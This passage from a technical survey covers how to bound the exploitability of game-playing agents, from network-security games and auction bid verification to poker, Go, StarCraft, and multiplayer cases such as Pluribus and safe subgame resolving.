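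*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) tried methods that sample in rounds, with a much smaller budget, to find good strategies for defending a computer network. Every result in that setting requires a slow simulation. On artificial games with 14 programs on each side, the budget allowed ten evaluations. One method would have started by sampling each of the 196 pairings 294 times, or 57,624 samples in total. That method and two related ones couldn't drop any pairings, so they gave no guarantee. They became competitive only when the budget was large enough to evaluate the whole table about 100 times. On the two network simulators, the budget didn't allow these methods any samples.

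The researchers' alternative is to certify only the equilibrium they found. What a player could gain by switching programs depends only on results against the programs the opponent actually uses. If the two sides have n₁ and n₂ programs, and the equilibrium uses s₁ and s₂ of them, the pairings that matter number

n₁s₂ + n₂s₁ − s₁s₂

If each side has 21 programs and uses two of them, 80 of the 441 pairings include a program in use. In a game about allocating soldiers to battlefields, each side used 12 programs, so 360 pairings did. The certificate can be computed even if some of these results are missing, as long as the tester has simulated the programs in use against each other. The calculation assigns each missing result the highest possible payoff, much as a pseudogame does with a closed branch.

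A precise bound still takes many simulations. Lanier and colleagues calculate that a bound of 0.05 takes about 512 simulations per pairing in a table with 30 programs on each side. At that rate, even the 80 pairings would take 41,000 simulations, 23 times as many as the researchers used to measure all 441 pairings four times each. The bounds that were tighter than 2τ in their tests use the true payoffs, and only the separate certificate can be computed without them. They nonetheless describe the new bounds as four to six times tighter than 2τ and computable by a tester who doesn't know the true payoffs.

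All these bounds cover only the programs on the list. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) distinguishes regret measured only over listed strategies from regret in the true game, which counts every strategy a player could switch to.

### From a few bids to every bid

A bidder in an auction has infinitely many possible bids, but a tester can try only some of them. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, showed when the tested bids are enough to bound what a bidder could gain with any bid.

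Suppose two bidders compete for an item, and the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. The item is worth 1 to one bidder, who currently bids 0, and her rival always bids 0.501. A tester who tries bids of 0, 0.5 and 1 for her finds that none earns her anything, because the first two lose and the third wins but costs her the item's full value. But a bid of 0.502 would earn her 0.498. The tester misses this gain because her payoff jumps when she outbids her rival, at a point between two of the bids he tried.

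Pieroth and Sandholm bound how much a grid of bids can miss by showing that such jumps are spread out. If only a few jumps fall between neighbouring grid points, the payoff changes smoothly from one point to the next for most samples. For the jumps to be spread out, bidders' valuations can't be too concentrated, and their bids can't change too quickly or too slowly as their valuations change. If bids changed too slowly, many different valuations would lead to almost the same bid, and the jumps would cluster around it.

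The tester then needs only samples of valuations and bids. When bidders' valuations are independent, the error in the estimated gain shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, ignoring logarithms. When valuations are dependent, a bidder can infer something about her rivals from her own valuation, so the tester has to group similar valuations together. Grouping adds an error that depends on how much the rivals' behaviour varies within a group. The method also covers several auctions with more than one item. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) uses a related idea for auctions held one after another, bounding the gain from every strategy by computing best responses at finitely many points.

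These bounds cover all strategies but are computed from a finite list, and they depend on knowing how payoffs behave between the points on the list. Nobody has a comparable result for Go, where moving a stone to an adjacent intersection can turn a win into a loss.

### Poker, Go and StarCraft

None of these methods has certified an agent for no-limit hold'em, Go or StarCraft. In poker the odds and payoff limits are known, so the obstacle is the size of the certificate. Going from 5 ranks to 13 made Leduc hold'em 18 times larger and the smallest certificate the researchers extracted 8 times larger. If certificates kept growing at that rate, one for no-limit hold'em would have about 10¹²⁰ nodes. This extrapolation is crude, but the computation would be unrealistic unless the estimate were too high by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰.

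Accepting an approximate bound helps only to a limited extent. If the certificate leaves one of the opponent's bet sizes closed, the developer has to assume that she makes that bet with every hand and wins the agent's whole stack of 200 big blinds. The developer could open the bet just far enough to show the agent folding, which limits the loss to the chips the agent has already put in. But an agent that folds to every unusual bet is easy to exploit, and if it sometimes calls, the certificate also has to cover the play after the call.

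A developer with a finished agent also can't choose its strategy to keep the certificate small. Many agents give some probability to almost every action, which leaves few branches that play can never reach. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to construct the smallest partial tree that proves a bound for a given strategy.

In Go, the only limits on the payoff of an unfinished game are usually a loss and a win. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can't replace them, because the cyclic attack showed that this estimate can be very wrong. So for a deterministic program, a partial tree gives no useful bound until it is a complete proof tree.

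StarCraft has the same problem with payoff limits. Any action the tester hasn't tried is a closed branch in which the opponent might win every time. At a billion actions per second, trying each of the roughly 10²⁶ possible first actions once would take about three billion years.

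## What changes with more than two players?

Almost all the bounds described so far apply to two-player zero-sum games, where an agent with zero exploitability cannot lose on average to any opponent as long as the players swap seats. With three or more players, an agent can follow an equilibrium exactly and still lose heavily. Low exploitability is therefore a much weaker guarantee, even when computing it is feasible.

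### Equilibria that don't mix

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria. Each strategy still guarantees its player the game value, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. A developer can therefore certify one strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to explain why they didn't simply aim for an equilibrium. In this game, players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. The players are evenly spaced in equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to arrange this.

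Suppose the ring is a clock face, and each of three players earns her distance in hours from her nearest neighbour. Each row of the table is an equilibrium in which everyone earns 4.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 12 o'clock | 4 o'clock | 8 o'clock |
| Second equilibrium | 8 o'clock | 12 o'clock | 4 o'clock |
| Third equilibrium | 4 o'clock | 8 o'clock | 12 o'clock |

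If player 1 follows the first equilibrium, player 2 the second and player 3 the third, they all stand at 12 o'clock and earn nothing. Any one of them could gain 6 by moving to 6 o'clock, even though each computed her equilibrium correctly.

### Two against one

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, she pays each of them 1 point. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2 points. But if players 2 and 3 both switch to tails, player 1 loses 2 points and they gain 1 each.

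Player 1 can protect herself only partly by randomising. If she plays heads with probability p, two opponents who both play tails win 2p from her on average, and two who both play heads win 2(1 − p). One of these amounts is always at least 1, so the best she can guarantee is an average loss of 1 point, although she earns 0 in equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, her guaranteed payoff would equal her equilibrium payoff. Here they differ, so there is no single value from which to measure exploitability.

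The rules of poker forbid players to cooperate like this, but opponents can cause the same loss without coordinating. A newcomer who plays heads among people used to playing tails loses 2 points every time.

### What the multiplayer measure leaves out

Researchers instead measure how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. For a list of strategies σ, one per player, player p's gain is

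A_p(σ) = max over τ_p of u_p(τ_p, σ₋p) − u_p(σ)

where σ₋p stands for the other players' strategies, which stay fixed. Some papers report the sum of these gains, NashConv, and others the largest, which Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, call the best-response gap. Both are zero exactly when the list is an equilibrium. A computer can calculate either one with a best response for each player, if the game is small enough.

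Neither measure accounts for players changing their strategies together. In the coin game, the list in which everyone plays heads scores zero on both measures, even though two players can take 2 points from the third by changing together.

The measures also describe a whole list of strategies, so they don't certify any one agent in it. In the Lemonade Stand Game, a list that has one player at 12 o'clock has a gap of 0 if the others stand at 4 and 8, but a gap of 6 if they also stand at 12. If a developer fills every seat but one with agents from a list with a small gap, a stranger in the last seat can't gain much by departing from the list's strategy for that seat. But the departure could still make one of the agents lose a lot, because the points it loses might go to another agent.

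### Pluribus against professionals

Pluribus starts with a blueprint strategy that CFR computed in eight days on one 64-core server, and it searches for a better strategy during play. Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats of 10,000 hands each. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. It won 47.7 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25.0. In the second, five copies played against one professional. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands, and their average loss was 32.7 mbb/h, with a standard error of 14.9.

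Brown and Sandholm had already used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on these results. Both are statistically significant at the 95% level in a one-sided test, but a two-sided interval for the first runs from a loss of about 1 mbb/h to a win of 97 mbb/h.

The second format resembles the multiplayer measure because only the human departs from a list in which everyone plays Pluribus. Six copies of Pluribus would each average zero over all the seats, so a reliable profit for a professional would have proved a lower bound on the gap. Both professionals lost, so the experiment proves no lower bound above zero, and it couldn't have proved an upper bound. In the first format, five players could depart from Pluribus's strategy at once, and the researchers didn't hide which player was the program. But they asked the professionals not to collude, so neither format tested a joint attack.

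Brown and Sandholm don't claim an exploitability bound for Pluribus. They write that its algorithms may not converge to an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games and have no known strong theoretical guarantees there. They doubt that playing an equilibrium would even be wise with more players, and their goal was to consistently beat human professionals. They also describe Pluribus's search as a form of unsafe subgame solving.

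### A new meaning for "safe"

With more than two players, subgame solving can't be judged by two-player exploitability, so Li and Huang call an update safe if it doesn't raise the best-response gap of the whole strategy profile. They assume that one player changes her strategy in one subgame while everyone else follows the blueprint.

The guarantee for two-player subgame solving relies on the opponent's gain being the program's loss. With three players, an update can move points between the opponents, as in this example from Li and Huang. Player 1 updates her strategy, player 2 can stay or leave but stays under the blueprint, and player 3 has no decisions.

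| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old strategy, whatever player 2 does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New strategy, player 2 stays | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| New strategy, player 2 leaves | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Player 2's best payoff against the new strategy is still 0, so checking only what she could win would not reveal a problem. But if she stays, she loses a point she could have kept by leaving, and the gap rises from 0 to 1. The only sign of this is that player 3 now wins more, so a certificate has to include a check on every opponent.

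Li and Huang's theorem limits the rise with four terms:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + ε + M + Θ

- A is the most the updating player could have gained by changing her strategy in the subgame against the blueprint opponents.
- ε is the part of that gain that her new strategy fails to collect.
- M adds up how much more than their blueprint values the opponents could win in the subgame, weighted by how likely play is to get there.
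- Θ limits how much the update can change the players' combined payoff. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut.

Because of A, even a clear improvement can count as harmful. Suppose player 2 in a two-player game can either end the game and win a point, or let player 1 choose between a draw and winning a point. In the blueprint, player 2 lets player 1 choose, and player 1 takes the draw, so each player could gain 1 by changing alone. If player 1 switches to taking the point, player 2 could then gain 2 by ending the game instead. The gap doubles from 1 to 2, while the sum of the gains stays at 2. "Safe" in this sense therefore describes the whole list and doesn't limit what the updating player herself can lose.

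### Testing the certificate

Li and Huang tested the theorem on three-player Leduc hold'em and on Kuhn poker with three to six players. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player antes one chip and gets one card from a four-card deck. There is one round of betting, with a single bet of one chip and no raises. The researchers called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and their program kept the blueprint unless the certificate showed that the update wasn't harmful.

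| Method, three players | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard re-solving | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Re-solving with weights like Pluribus's | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The certificate never accepted a harmful update, but it rejected many harmless ones. With standard re-solving in Kuhn poker, 71% of updates were harmless and the certificate accepted 41%.

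In six-player Kuhn poker, re-solving took a median of 170 minutes and the certificate 27 seconds. Measuring the whole game's gap directly took about as long as the certificate, so the certificate saved no time there. It should help more in larger games. When the subgame stayed the same size and the rest of the game grew, the certificate still took about 2 milliseconds, while the direct measurement went from 2 milliseconds to 145.

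The theorem is still far from certifying Pluribus. The form of the certificate in these tests uses each player's possible gain against the blueprint in the full game, which nobody can compute in six-player hold'em. A simpler form doesn't need those gains but rejects more updates. It accepted 73 of 162 in random three-player games, compared with 104 for the other form. The permitted increases also add up, so ten updates at a tolerance of 0.02 could raise the gap by 0.2 antes. Li and Huang suggest attaching the certificate to systems like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the game. Pluribus usually stops searching earlier, and they call that case the main open problem.

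### How large a game can anyone solve?

Finding an equilibrium is also harder with more players. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one when you add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff makes the total zero.

*Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) writes the conditions for an equilibrium as equations. For each sequence of actions, the probability of using it times the amount it loses compared with a best response must be zero. A general-purpose solver then looks for strategies that satisfy all the equations. It solved three-player Kuhn poker in under 2.5 seconds after Ganzfried removed some clearly bad actions, but couldn't solve the full game in 24 hours.

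The solver divides the range of each unknown into smaller pieces, but some of these ranges were infinite. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) proved finite limits for them. For example, no sequence can lose more than the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which is 6 chips. All eight versions with added limits solved the full game in under 17 seconds, and the fastest took 0.6 seconds. In the solutions, no player could gain more than 10⁻¹² chips by changing strategy alone, although Ganzfried notes that these checks are numerical and not exact certificates.

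That game has 48 information sets, compared with 1.4 × 10¹³ in two-player limit hold'em. Adding a fifth card raises the number to 60, and an exact method failed to solve the five-card game in eight hours. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) therefore approximates equilibria of the five- and six-card versions. In the five-card game, CFR did well for several hundred rounds and then became much worse, which can happen because its convergence guarantee doesn't cover three players. The paper's method improved steadily and reached a gap of 0.0016 chips. However, the method can't store a game as large as three-player Leduc hold'em.

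### What the hardness result rules out

A developer could avoid computing an equilibrium by training agents to imitate experts who already play one. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that these agents can be highly exploitable even if they reach each situation and take each action exactly as often as the experts do. Recordings of the experts' play contain no information about situations the experts never reached, and an opponent can steer the game into those situations. If the experts reach every situation, exact matching recovers their equilibrium.

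In practice the match is only approximate. Bergerault and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-hard to compute the smallest gap among all strategies that differ from some equilibrium by a given amount, even for two-player games that fit in a table of known payoffs. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

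Unless such an algorithm exists, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time method that returns the smallest possible gap for every game and imitation error. That gap is a lower bound on how exploitable the copies are, so the theorem doesn't rule out an upper bound. A tester can also still measure how exploitable particular strategies are in such a table, which takes only one best response per player. Bergerault and colleagues add that valid formulas for the bound may exist, even if they are slow to evaluate.

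They also prove an upper bound for games in which each expert's strategy is best whatever the others do. If the copies' action probabilities differ from the experts' by at most ε on average, the gap is at most

2nε / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of players and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With three players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 60, while the largest possible gap is 200. With ε = 0.01 it is 600, which is useless. In most games, including poker, the best strategy depends on what the opponents do. The bound then needs an extra term for how much a player's best response can change when the others' strategies change slightly, and in some games that term is large enough to make the bound useless for any ε above zero.
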